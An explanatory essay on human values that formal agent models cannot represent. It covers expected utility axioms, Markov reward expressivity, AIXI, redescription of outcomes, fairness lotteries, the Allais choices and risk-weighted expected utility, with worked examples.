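# Human values that formal agent frameworks cannot represent

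## What do formal models of agents assume, and when do they fail to represent a value?

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that has preferences and acts on them. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use such models to define rational choice, predict behaviour and design machines that pursue goals. The best known is expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns a number to each outcome and picks the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, applies the same idea to long sequences of actions. AIXI is an idealised reinforcement learner that starts with no knowledge of the particular world it is in. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a more recent theory in which an agent's preferences are about which computations the universe runs.

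Each of these models has free parts that users can set, such as utilities, rewards or probabilities, and fixed parts, which are assumptions about the structure of preferences. Some human values do not fit these assumptions. For example, some people care about suffering that nobody will ever observe, and others would rather toss a coin for a scarce medicine than hand it to one of two equally needy patients. A model *excludes* a value when no setting of its free parts yields the preferences that the value requires. Whether a model excludes a particular value depends on the model's exact assumptions and on what it means to "represent" a value.

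### Preferences over lotteries

Expected utility theory starts from outcomes and lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a sure outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1. Write *A* ≽ *B* when the agent likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *A* ∼ *B* when it is indifferent. The lottery *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* yields *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, laid down four axioms for such preferences. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

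- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, *A* ≽ *B* or *B* ≽ *A*. Someone who likes an apple and a banana equally satisfies this, while someone with no view at all on how justice compares with mercy does not.
- *Transitivity*: if *A* ≽ *B* and *B* ≽ *C*, then *A* ≽ *C*. Someone who ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate must rank the apple above the chocolate.
- *Independence*: *A* ≽ *B* exactly when *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ≽ *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, for any third lottery *C* and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate" when the coins have the same weight.
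- *Continuity*: if *A* ≽ *B* ≽ *C*, then some probability *p* makes *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* ∼ *B*. Some chance of the apple, with chocolate otherwise, is exactly as good as the banana for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. In the proof, the best outcome, here the apple, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, the chocolate, gets 0. By continuity, the agent finds the banana exactly as good as some gamble between the apple and the chocolate. If that gamble has a 0.6 chance of the apple, the banana gets a utility of 0.6. By independence, replacing the banana with this gamble inside any larger lottery doesn't change how the agent ranks that lottery. A half chance of the banana and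 a half chance of the chocolate is therefore as good as a 0.3 chance of the apple and a 0.7 chance of the chocolate. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the apple in this way, and that chance is its expected utility.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, and any other pair would do as long as the apple got the larger number, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states that the utility function is unique up to a change from *u* to *au* + *b* with *a* > 0, so only its scale and zero point can change. A utility of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares the numbers to the form of a sentence and the preference ordering to its meaning. Two different utility functions can mean the same thing, as two differently worded sentences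 can. On this view, a value that a model excludes is like a meaning that a language has no sentence for.

The theorem holds in both directions, so a preference that breaks even one axiom has no utility function of this kind. But an outcome can be anything from a piece of fruit to the complete history of a life, and whether a preference breaks an axiom can depend on how outcomes are defined.

### Rewards, policies and the discounted sum

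Reinforcement learning usually describes its problems as Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states that the environment can be in, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each step, and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. A policy says what the agent does in each state, possibly at random. When the agent follows a policy it produces a trajectory of states and actions, *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on, whose return is the discounted sum

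*G* = *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … = Σ *γ*ᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the return. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard small example, a grid of four cells by three with one goal cell and one cell on fire. The agent gets +1 for entering the goal and −1 for entering the fire, and each move has a 35% chance of slipping sideways.

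"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to reinforcement learning by treating whole trajectories as the outcomes. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, the four axioms allow any function from trajectories to numbers. A discounted sum of Markov rewards is much more restrictive, because the same act in the same state must earn the same reward every time, and the rewards combine only by addition. Reinforcement learning thus assumes the four axioms and more. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, nevertheless conjectured in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. This is called the reward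 hypothesis, and much of the research on what rewards can express is an attempt to test it.

### AIXI

The agent in a Markov decision process sees the state, but AIXI, which comes from Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), does not. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. In the version in *Quantum AIXI* (2025), the reward lies between 0 and 1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where these percepts come from, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that it treats every computable reward function as a hypothesis too. A hypothesis starts with a weight of 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so ten more bits reduce the starting weight to about a thousandth. Bayes' rule then moves weight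 towards the hypotheses that better predicted the history, which is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The weighted average of all these environments is the Bayesian mixture, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the mixture is uncomputable.

AIXI receives its reward as part of its percept. Hutter presents the theory as parameterless, and it has no place for a designer to specify a utility function. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that AIXI therefore models only agents that maximise an external reward signal. A designer who wants AIXI to hold a value has to build an environment that gives the right rewards.

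### What it means to represent a value

Suppose a parent reads to one child, Ann or Ben, on each of two evenings, and wants each child to have one evening. A Markov decision process can represent this with two states, "first evening" and "second evening", and two actions, "Ann" and "Ben". If the parent does not randomise, there are four policies. Two of them are fair, Ann then Ben and Ben then Ann.

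The weakest requirement for a reward function is that it make the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that this is nearly always possible. For any stationary deterministic policy, which fixes a single action for each state, the reward can be 0 whenever the agent takes that action and −1 whenever it takes another. The policy then earns 0 in total, and no policy can earn more. Skalse and Abate remark that the question of what rewards can represent would be rather trivial if "represent" meant only this.

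When applied to the parent, the recipe produces the right optimal policy but ranks the others wrongly. If the target is "Ann then Ben" and *γ* = 0.9, that policy scores 0, reading to Ann twice scores −0.9, and reading to Ben twice scores −1. "Ben then Ann" is exactly as fair as the target, but it scores −1.9 and comes last.

Changing the rewards cannot fix this. Let *a*₁ and *b*₁ be the rewards for reading to Ann and to Ben on the first evening, and *a*₂ and *b*₂ those for the second. The fair policies score *a*₁ + *γb*₂ and *b*₁ + *γa*₂. The unfair ones score *a*₁ + *γa*₂ and *b*₁ + *γb*₂. Both pairs have the same total, *a*₁ + *b*₁ + *γ*(*a*₂ + *b*₂), so the fair policies cannot both score higher than both unfair ones. Abel and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which the agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. They prove more generally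 that no Markov reward function can express some tasks in some environments, whether one defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories.

Some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward even if the reward only has to make the right policies optimal. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is "always go in the same direction", where any direction will do. If always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is any policy that mixes the two. A Markov reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because randomising is optimal only when each of the three moves is optimal too. Such failures are fairly common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting.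 In nearly all settings, no reward function fitted some of the sets, and the share of sets with a fitting reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

How a reward function ranks policies below the best one matters because agents rarely find the best one. Skalse and Abate point out that in a robotics problem a globally optimal policy is usually out of reach, so training ends with an imperfect policy and the reward has to rank tolerable policies above terrible ones. In the grid world, the instruction to reach the goal quickly doesn't specify whether it is worse to walk into the fire or to stand still forever, though a person who gave that instruction would have a firm opinion. Subramani and colleagues add that a correct ranking is also more likely to give useful guidance during training, which is one reason they compare formalisms by the policy orderings they can produce.

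It seems fair to count a wrong ranking against a model only when different things happen under the policies being ranked, as they plainly do for Ann and Ben. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. No reward function can rank one above the other, but it is hard to see what real goal would require such a ranking. Bowling and colleagues take cases like this as a sign that defining goals purely by behaviour can mislead.

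The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem uses the most demanding sense of "represent", in which the utility function must rank all lotteries correctly, including those that no policy could produce in the given environment. Reinforcement learning tends to consider only the lotteries that some policy can produce. Bowling and colleagues instead start with preferences over histories and add the environment afterwards. The difference matters when an agent changes environments or does not know which one it is in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function suits all of them. Human values seem to need the stronger sense, since a parent who cares about fairness still cares about it after moving house.

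If one judges policies only by the lotteries they produce, an agent that ranks all lotteries correctly also ranks all policies correctly, and an agent that ranks all policies correctly also identifies the best one. Neither implication holds in reverse. The objection that a model excludes a value is therefore most serious when the model cannot even make the right policy optimal. If the model can do only that, the claim that it represents the value is weak.

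### Excluded, or only awkward to write down

Many complaints about reward functions are about how hard they are to specify, not about values they cannot represent. Abel and colleagues quote a remark by Michael Littman and co-authors that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. That is true, but a suitable penalty may well exist even though nobody has found it.

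Bowling and colleagues show that a reward can express any preference over histories that satisfies the four axioms, if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Given a utility function *u* for such a preference, they set the reward at each step to the change in utility that the step caused: *u*(history including the new step) − *u*(history before it). When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus a constant. This construction requires a complete memory of the history, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute the reward at all.

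The same approach works for the parent's problem. Fairness becomes easy to express if the reward on the second evening depends on who had the first, or if the state records that fact. Over many evenings, the state would need a running count. So Markov rewards over the two bare states cannot express the value, while a model with a richer state can, with more work. Whether a value can be expressed always depends on the model and on what it lets its user set. It also depends on the environment. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward function can express the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state" once somebody has listed the states from which return is possible, but Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses it in every environment.

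Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a task in a finite environment and either finds a reward function that represents it or establishes that none exists. A policy's expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. Requiring good policies to have higher expected returns than bad ones therefore gives a set of linear inequalities with the rewards as unknowns. The algorithm solves these in polynomial time, but it needs full knowledge of the environment and rewards that can take any real value. If the rewards may take only finitely many values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

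Models that can represent more values tend to be harder to use. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, pair by pair, and suspect that no general method can optimise the most expressive of them in practice. Less expressive models therefore stay in use despite the values they leave out. Their assumptions are listed below, and the axioms of expected utility theory also apply to the standard forms of reinforcement learning and AIXI.

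| Assumption | What it requires | Model it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Expected utility theory |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers | Expected utility theory |
| Continuity | No outcome is so good or bad that other considerations cannot outweigh a small enough probability of it | Expected utility theory |
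| Statewise dominance | An act whose result is at least as good in every possible state is at least as good overall | Expected utility theory and several of its rivals |
| Boundedness | Utilities lie between a fixed lowest and a fixed highest number | AIXI, discounted reinforcement learning and some versions of expected utility theory |
| Time consistency | The plan that is best now will still be best when the time comes, if the agent learns nothing new | Reinforcement learning with a constant discount factor |
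| Memorylessness | What has already happened does not change how the agent ranks possible futures | Markov decision processes |
| Reward within the percept | Everything the agent cares about reaches it through what it perceives | AIXI |
| Monotonicity principle | A universe that runs more computations is never worse | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |

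## Can any value be rescued by describing outcomes in more detail?

The parent who wants one evening with each child became easy to model once the state recorded who had the first evening. Modellers can treat almost any value that a model seems to exclude in a similar way, by adding whatever the agent cares about to the description of the outcomes. The preference that seemed to break an axiom then no longer does. This is called *redescription*. Defenders of the independence axiom apply it to fair lotteries and to the Allais choices, a pair of decisions about gambles in which many people break that axiom. The worry is that redescription can fit every possible behaviour, in which case the axioms rule nothing out.

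### The last mango

A dinner guest who likes mangoes takes the riper one when the bowl holds two. When only that mango is left, she takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last piece. Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) uses examples like this to argue that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent just by comparing them with each other.

The options are the riper mango (*r*), the other mango (*s*) and nothing (*n*). The guest chooses *r* from {*r*, *s*, *n*} but *n* from {*r*, *n*}. The first choice requires *u*(*r*) > *u*(*n*) and the second requires *u*(*n*) > *u*(*r*), so no utility function over these three options fits her. She also breaks Chernoff's condition, which requires that an agent who picks *x* and rejects *y* from a small menu not pick *y* from a larger menu that still contains *x*. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya,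 Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) describes this as one of the weakest consistency conditions in the literature, but nobody who knows the guest's reason would call her irrational.

Their repair pairs each option with the menu it comes from, then merges pairs that don't differ in any way relevant to the agent's criterion. Taking mango *r* from a bowl of two counts as the same outcome as taking it from a bowl of three, but taking it when it is the last one counts as a different outcome. The three outcomes are then "a mango, with others left", "nothing" and "the last mango", and assigning them utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fits all the guest's choices.

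Merging lets this repair predict choices across menus. A guest who takes a mango from a bowl of two must, on this model, also take one from a bowl of three. Without merging, every menu would have its own outcomes, and her behaviour at one dinner would imply nothing about the next. But the modeller has to know which pairs to merge, and can't learn this from her choices alone. The guest's rule might cover every kind of fruit or only mangoes, or it might apply only when older people are at the table. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore accept that their repair doesn't remove Sen's main point, that one has to know what the agent is trying to do.

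Some cases that look similar need much less added detail. In an example from the 1950s by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner offered steak or fish orders the fish. The waiter then remembers that frog's legs and snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak. In his experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs, and he trusts only good restaurants to cook steak. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, fish 6 and a bad steak 0. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the kitchen is good, steak has an expected utility of 5, so he orders fish. If the longer menu raises that chance to 90%, the expected utility of steak rises to 9, so he switches. Ordinary expected utility theory can represent him because the longer menu changed his beliefs but not his values.

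Luce and Raiffa's other example is harder. An arbitrator divides 10 units between two parties and wants both to fall equally short of the most they could have received. At 5 and 5, each falls short by 5. If divisions that give the first party more than 5 are then ruled out, an even split gives that party its maximum, while the second still falls short by 5. The arbitrator therefore moves to 2.5 and 7.5, although the even split is still available. Nobody can state this value without mentioning the menu of available divisions, so the description of each outcome has to include the menu.

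The description of an outcome may also have to include who chose it. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) points out that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. A guest who wouldn't take the last mango herself may happily eat it if her host puts it on her plate.

### One broken promise against two

Who makes the choice matters even more for duties. Carla has promised to help a friend move house, but if she keeps her promise, her colleagues David and Eva will each break a promise they would otherwise keep. She keeps it anyway, because she thinks it is wrong to break a promise even to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. If we describe the outcomes only by the number of broken promises, Carla has chosen two over one, even though she believes broken promises are bad.

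It is easy to redescribe the outcomes so that they record who breaks each promise. Suppose each promise Carla breaks has a utility of −10 and each promise somebody else breaks has a utility of −1. Keeping her word then scores −2, because others break two promises, and breaking it scores −10. If she also refuses to break one promise today to stop herself from breaking two next week, the outcomes must record *when* she breaks a promise too, because breaking one (−10) still scores higher than breaking two (−20). Her utility function then has to change as the weeks pass, which makes her preferences less consistent over time.

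Philosophers call this *consequentializing*. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right exactly when its outcome is the best available, and consequentializers try to turn every rival moral theory into a version of it. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an act that a theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory bans promise-breaking absolutely, Dreier gives a broken promise a negative weight that no other good can offset, which the continuity axiom forbids. Dreier wanted to spare defenders of common-sense morality an awkward position, since anyone who rejects consequentialism seems to hold that people should sometimes do less good than they could. Douglas Portmore later defended a version in which outcomes are good or bad relative to each agent, so two people may rank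 the same outcomes differently.

Brown argues that the programme can't succeed for every theory. He treats a moral theory as a rule that takes an agent and a finite set of possible worlds, the outcomes of that agent's available acts, and marks some of them as permissible. A theory is consequentialist if the permissible worlds are always the best ones according to exactly one complete ranking of worlds. He proves that this holds exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

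- *Agent neutrality*: two agents who face the same set of worlds may choose the same ones.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one world in every set is permissible.
- *Dominance*: if *x* is permissible and *y* is wrong in one set, then *y* is wrong in every set that contains *x*.

Carla's principle violates agent neutrality. She must choose the world where David and Eva break their promises over the world where she breaks hers, but David, given the same two options, would have to choose the world where Carla breaks hers. A theory with absolute prohibitions fails the second condition if an agent can face a situation where every option violates somebody's rights.

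Dominance fails for theories that require only a good enough result. In Brown's example, an act is permissible if it achieves at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96 and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes permissible, although the option worth 100 is available in both cases. As in the mango problem, a third option changes how the other two compare.

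Agent neutrality isn't a requirement of expected utility theory, which models one agent at a time and doesn't need Carla and David to share a utility function. Carla's duty is excluded only if everyone has to maximise the same thing. Brown considers rescuing the programme by ranking pairs of a world and an agent, but objects that the ranking would no longer be unique. No choice depends on how "this world, for Carla" compares with "that world, for David", so one could reverse such comparisons freely, and there would be no single thing called "the good". That seems a fair complaint against a theory of *the* good, but it matters much less to somebody who only wants a utility function that represents Carla's values correctly.

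Others dispute the result even for moral theory. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a version of consequentialism in which agents assess states of the world in the first person, and argues that this reconciles agent-neutral consequentialism with constraints like Carla's. *Agent-neutral deontology* (Dougherty 2011) argues that a theory of duties can also be agent-neutral, and that its supporters and consequentialists need not disagree about which acts are right.

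Brown also concedes that his proof counts choices nobody could face, such as a choice between worlds in which the chooser never existed. If only possible choices count, perhaps no world that Carla could bring about is one that David could bring about, and agent neutrality rules nothing out. Dominance seems open to the same objection, because a complete world includes the facts about what else its inhabitants could have done, so strictly speaking the same world never appears on two menus. The objection doesn't apply to moral dilemmas. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has a top option, so the model can predict what a person in a dilemma will do, but it can't represent her conviction that whatever she does will be wrong.

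### When no behaviour breaks an axiom

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2018) treated complete histories as outcomes, which is the most detailed description possible. A recipe like Skalse and Abate's, which rewards the agent for doing whatever a policy prescribes, then makes any deterministic policy optimal, even one that depends on everything that has happened so far. Shah's examples of agents that maximise expected utility in this way include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A.

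People often defend the axioms by saying that an agent who breaks them can be exploited. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with and less money. But if an outcome is a whole history, she may have enjoyed the swapping. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), which sets out Shah's argument before resisting its conclusion, compares her to an airline passenger who pays to fly out and back and doesn't feel cheated.

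Shah's point is strongest when there is no uncertainty. Most of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are about lotteries, and if each act leads to one known history, the rest require only a transitive ranking of histories. An agent never lives through the same history twice, so its behaviour can't violate that requirement. When there is uncertainty, the axioms still constrain a person who reports her preferences over all lotteries, but an observer who sees only what an agent does learns very little from being told it maximises expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists this limitation of expected utility analyses: they are only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave.

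Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar point about rewards in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). If the reward can depend on the whole observed history as well as the present state of the environment, then for any policy and any initial probabilities over environments, some reward function makes that policy optimal. Without further assumptions, we can't use such rewards to distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour. Kosoy thinks rewards that depend only on the state better model an agent with goals.

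Limiting what outcomes may contain can restore content to the claim that an agent maximizes utility. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) lets utility depend only on the state in which the world ends up. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but its policy is always to stay put. For this policy to be optimal, any state *X* must be at least as good as any other state *Y*, because the agent stays in *X* when it could move to *Y*. By the same reasoning, *Y* must be at least as good as *X*, so all final states must be equally good. If rewards along the way are allowed, this result no longer holds, and every policy is optimal for some rewards.

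This limit also excludes values people actually hold. Carla cares about who broke a promise and the parent cares about who had the first evening, and both are facts about the past. A rule strict enough to exclude the twitching robot will exclude Carla and the parent too, unless the final state happens to contain a record of what they care about.

### Differences that are rational to care about

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a more selective limit, under which two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly, so his preferences are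 circular. Maurice can reply that "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains" are different outcomes. On Broome's rule, that defence works only if it is rational to care about the difference. If the charge of cowardice is silly, staying at home is a single outcome and Maurice's preferences are intransitive.

The rule gives sensible results in the earlier cases. The guest keeps her extra outcome because it is rational to mind taking the last mango. The robot doesn't get an extra outcome, because it is hard to think of any reason to prefer a history with a twitch to the left at noon over one with a twitch to the right.

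One objection is that someone now has to decide which preferences are rational, a judgement the formalism was meant to avoid. Economists like expected utility theory partly because it takes people's ends as given and requires only consistency. Broome accepts this consequence, arguing that someone who refuses to call any basic preference irrational can't keep consistency as a requirement either, since every apparent inconsistency can be explained away. Sen agrees that the standard has to come from outside, from objectives, values or norms, and goes further, concluding that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused.

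How much of a problem it is to describe outcomes in more detail depends on what we use the framework for. If we already know what an agent values, we lose nothing by including those concerns in the outcomes. But we can no longer show that a stranger is irrational from her choices alone, or predict an unfamiliar agent's behavior from the axioms alone.

The axioms still have a more modest use, as a check on the modeller's description of outcomes rather than on the agent's rationality. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses separability, the condition that preferences about some features of an outcome don't depend on the features that stay the same. Suppose someone wants her four friends to be equally happy. She wants the fourth friend's happiness to be at level 2 when the other three are at 2, and at level 8 when they are at 8, so her preferences over lists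 of happiness levels are not separable. Schwarz suggests that such a failure may mean the list leaves out something the agent cares about, which here is presumably equality.

### Outcomes that cannot happen

Even a redescription that everybody accepts creates a technical problem. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and his theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every such function. Broome calls this the *rectangular field assumption*, because the acts must fill the whole grid of states and outcomes.

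Suppose the guest doesn't yet know whether the bowl holds two mangoes or one. With the plain outcomes "mango" and "nothing", there are 2² = 4 acts, and she could carry out all of them: always take, never take, take only from two, take only from one. After the redescription, there are three outcomes and 3² = 9 acts. But "the last mango" can't result from a bowl of two, and "a mango, with others left" can't result from a bowl of one, so only four of the nine acts are possible.

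The theorem needs the other five because Savage's method identifies which state an agent thinks more likely by offering her a choice between two bets that swap the same prizes between the states. One bet gives the guest "a mango, with others left" if the bowl holds two and "the last mango" if it holds one, which is what happens when she takes a mango. The reverse bet would have her take the last mango from a bowl of two. Nobody can offer her that, and it isn't clear what it would mean for her to have a preference about it. Describing outcomes in more detail creates more of these impossible acts.

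One response is to accept such preferences as a harmless fiction, and another is to change the theory. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, has agents rank propositions such as "I take the last mango" and doesn't require every outcome to be possible in every state. However, an agent's preferences then usually determine its probabilities and utilities less precisely. More than one assignment of probabilities can fit the same ranking, and the utilities can vary by more than their scale and zero point.

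## Does the independence axiom leave room for fairness and for caring about risk?

Defenders of the independence axiom usually answer a counterexample by redescribing its outcomes. How much they need to do this depends on which preferences the axiom excludes without redescription. Some people violate the axiom because they want chance to settle a tie between two people with equal claims, and others because they will give up a better average result to be certain of a good one.

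### One treatment, two patients

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case about fairness against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which applied the axioms of expected utility theory to the choices of a whole society. Suppose a doctor has one indivisible dose of a drug and two patients, Rosa and Boris, who need it equally. Write *R* for "Rosa gets the dose" and *B* for "Boris gets the dose". The doctor is indifferent between *R* and *B*, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick a patient, because the toss gives both of them a chance. Two lines show that this breaks independence:

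- Since *R* ∼ *B*, mixing each of them half and half with *B* can't create a preference, so ½*R* + ½*B* ∼ ½*B* + ½*B*.
- The left side is the coin toss and the right side is just *B*, so the doctor must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the dose to Boris.

The problem also arises without an exact tie. The expected utility of the toss is the average of *u*(*R*) and *u*(*B*), which is never higher than the larger of the two, so no utilities for these outcomes make the toss better than both. If Rosa is slightly sicker, so that *R* has a utility of 10 and *B* has 9.9, the toss has an expected utility of 9.95 and the doctor has to give Rosa the dose.

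The doctor also breaks statewise dominance. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, lay out the options by how the coin lands, much like this:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Rosa | Rosa gets it | Rosa gets it |
| Give the dose to Boris | Boris gets it | Boris gets it |
| Toss for it | Rosa gets it | Boris gets it |

If the coin lands heads, tossing and choosing Rosa have the same result. If it lands tails, the results differ, but the doctor considers them equally good. Choosing Rosa is therefore at least as good as tossing in both states, so statewise dominance requires it to be at least as good overall. Violating statewise dominance is a more serious charge than violating independence, because many theorists who give up independence keep statewise dominance. It is hard to explain how one option can be better than another when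 none of its possible results is better. Diamond's own answer was that a society, unlike an individual, may care about how it reaches a result as well as about the result.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers a coin toss to choosing either of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. If she considers only what can still happen, he is right. But the loser of each later toss could make the same argument, so she would never hand over the treat. The mother replies that Benjamin has had his chance.

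### The Allais choices

Expected utility theory does allow one kind of caution, which arises when each extra dollar matters less to someone than the one before. She can then prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. For example, if her utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.7 for $50 and 1 for $100, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 she gets from the sure $50.

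This explanation isn't always available. Suppose an official who values every life equally can save 50 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 100. Her utility is the number of lives saved, so both options have an expected utility of 50 and she has to be indifferent. If she prefers the certain rescue, the theory can represent her preference only by valuing the second 50 people less than the first 50, which she denies doing. A sum of rewards has the same limit, because it can't represent caution about the total.

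The French economist Maurice Allais found choices that no utilities fit at all. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets and two separate decisions, one between *A* and *B* and the other between *C* and *D*:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| *B* | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| *C* | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
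| *D* | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose *A* over *B*, because *A* makes them rich for certain, and *D* over *C*, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and let *u*₁ and *u*₅ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Choosing *A* requires *u*₁ > 0.10*u*₅ + 0.89*u*₁, which simplifies to 0.11*u*₁ > 0.10*u*₅. Choosing *D* requires 0.10*u*₅ > 0.11*u*₁, which contradicts the first inequality.

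The table shows that the independence axiom is responsible. *A* and *B* pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do *C* and *D*. On the other eleven tickets, *A* matches *C* and *B* matches *D*. The second decision is therefore the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both gambles. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* draws the usual conclusion that removing something common to both options should not affect preference. Allais thought it should, because the shared 89% makes *A* certain in the first decision, and a prudent person might value that certainty for its own sake.

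### Weighting results by their rank

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) develops a theory for people like the cautious official. It keeps utilities and probabilities and adds a risk function *r*, which describes how much an agent cares about a given chance of doing better. Order the possible results from worst to best, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and let *pᵢ* be the probability of getting *xᵢ* or something better. The *risk-weighted expected utility* of a gamble is

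*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*pₙ*)[*u*(*xₙ*) − *u*(*xₙ*₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst result, which she is sure to reach or exceed. She then adds each possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), the weight she gives to her probability *p* of getting it. The function *r* never decreases, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its value. The official's gamble is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 lives, so she prefers to save 50 for certain while still counting every life equally.

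The same function fits the Allais choices. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2:

- *A* scores 1, because its worst result is $1 million.
- *B* scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so *A* is better.
- *C* scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- *D* scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so *D* is better.

Any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same two choices. The 1% chance of nothing lowers the value of *B* by almost 0.02 when the alternative is certainty, while the drop from an 11% to a 10% chance of winning lowers the value of *D* only slightly.

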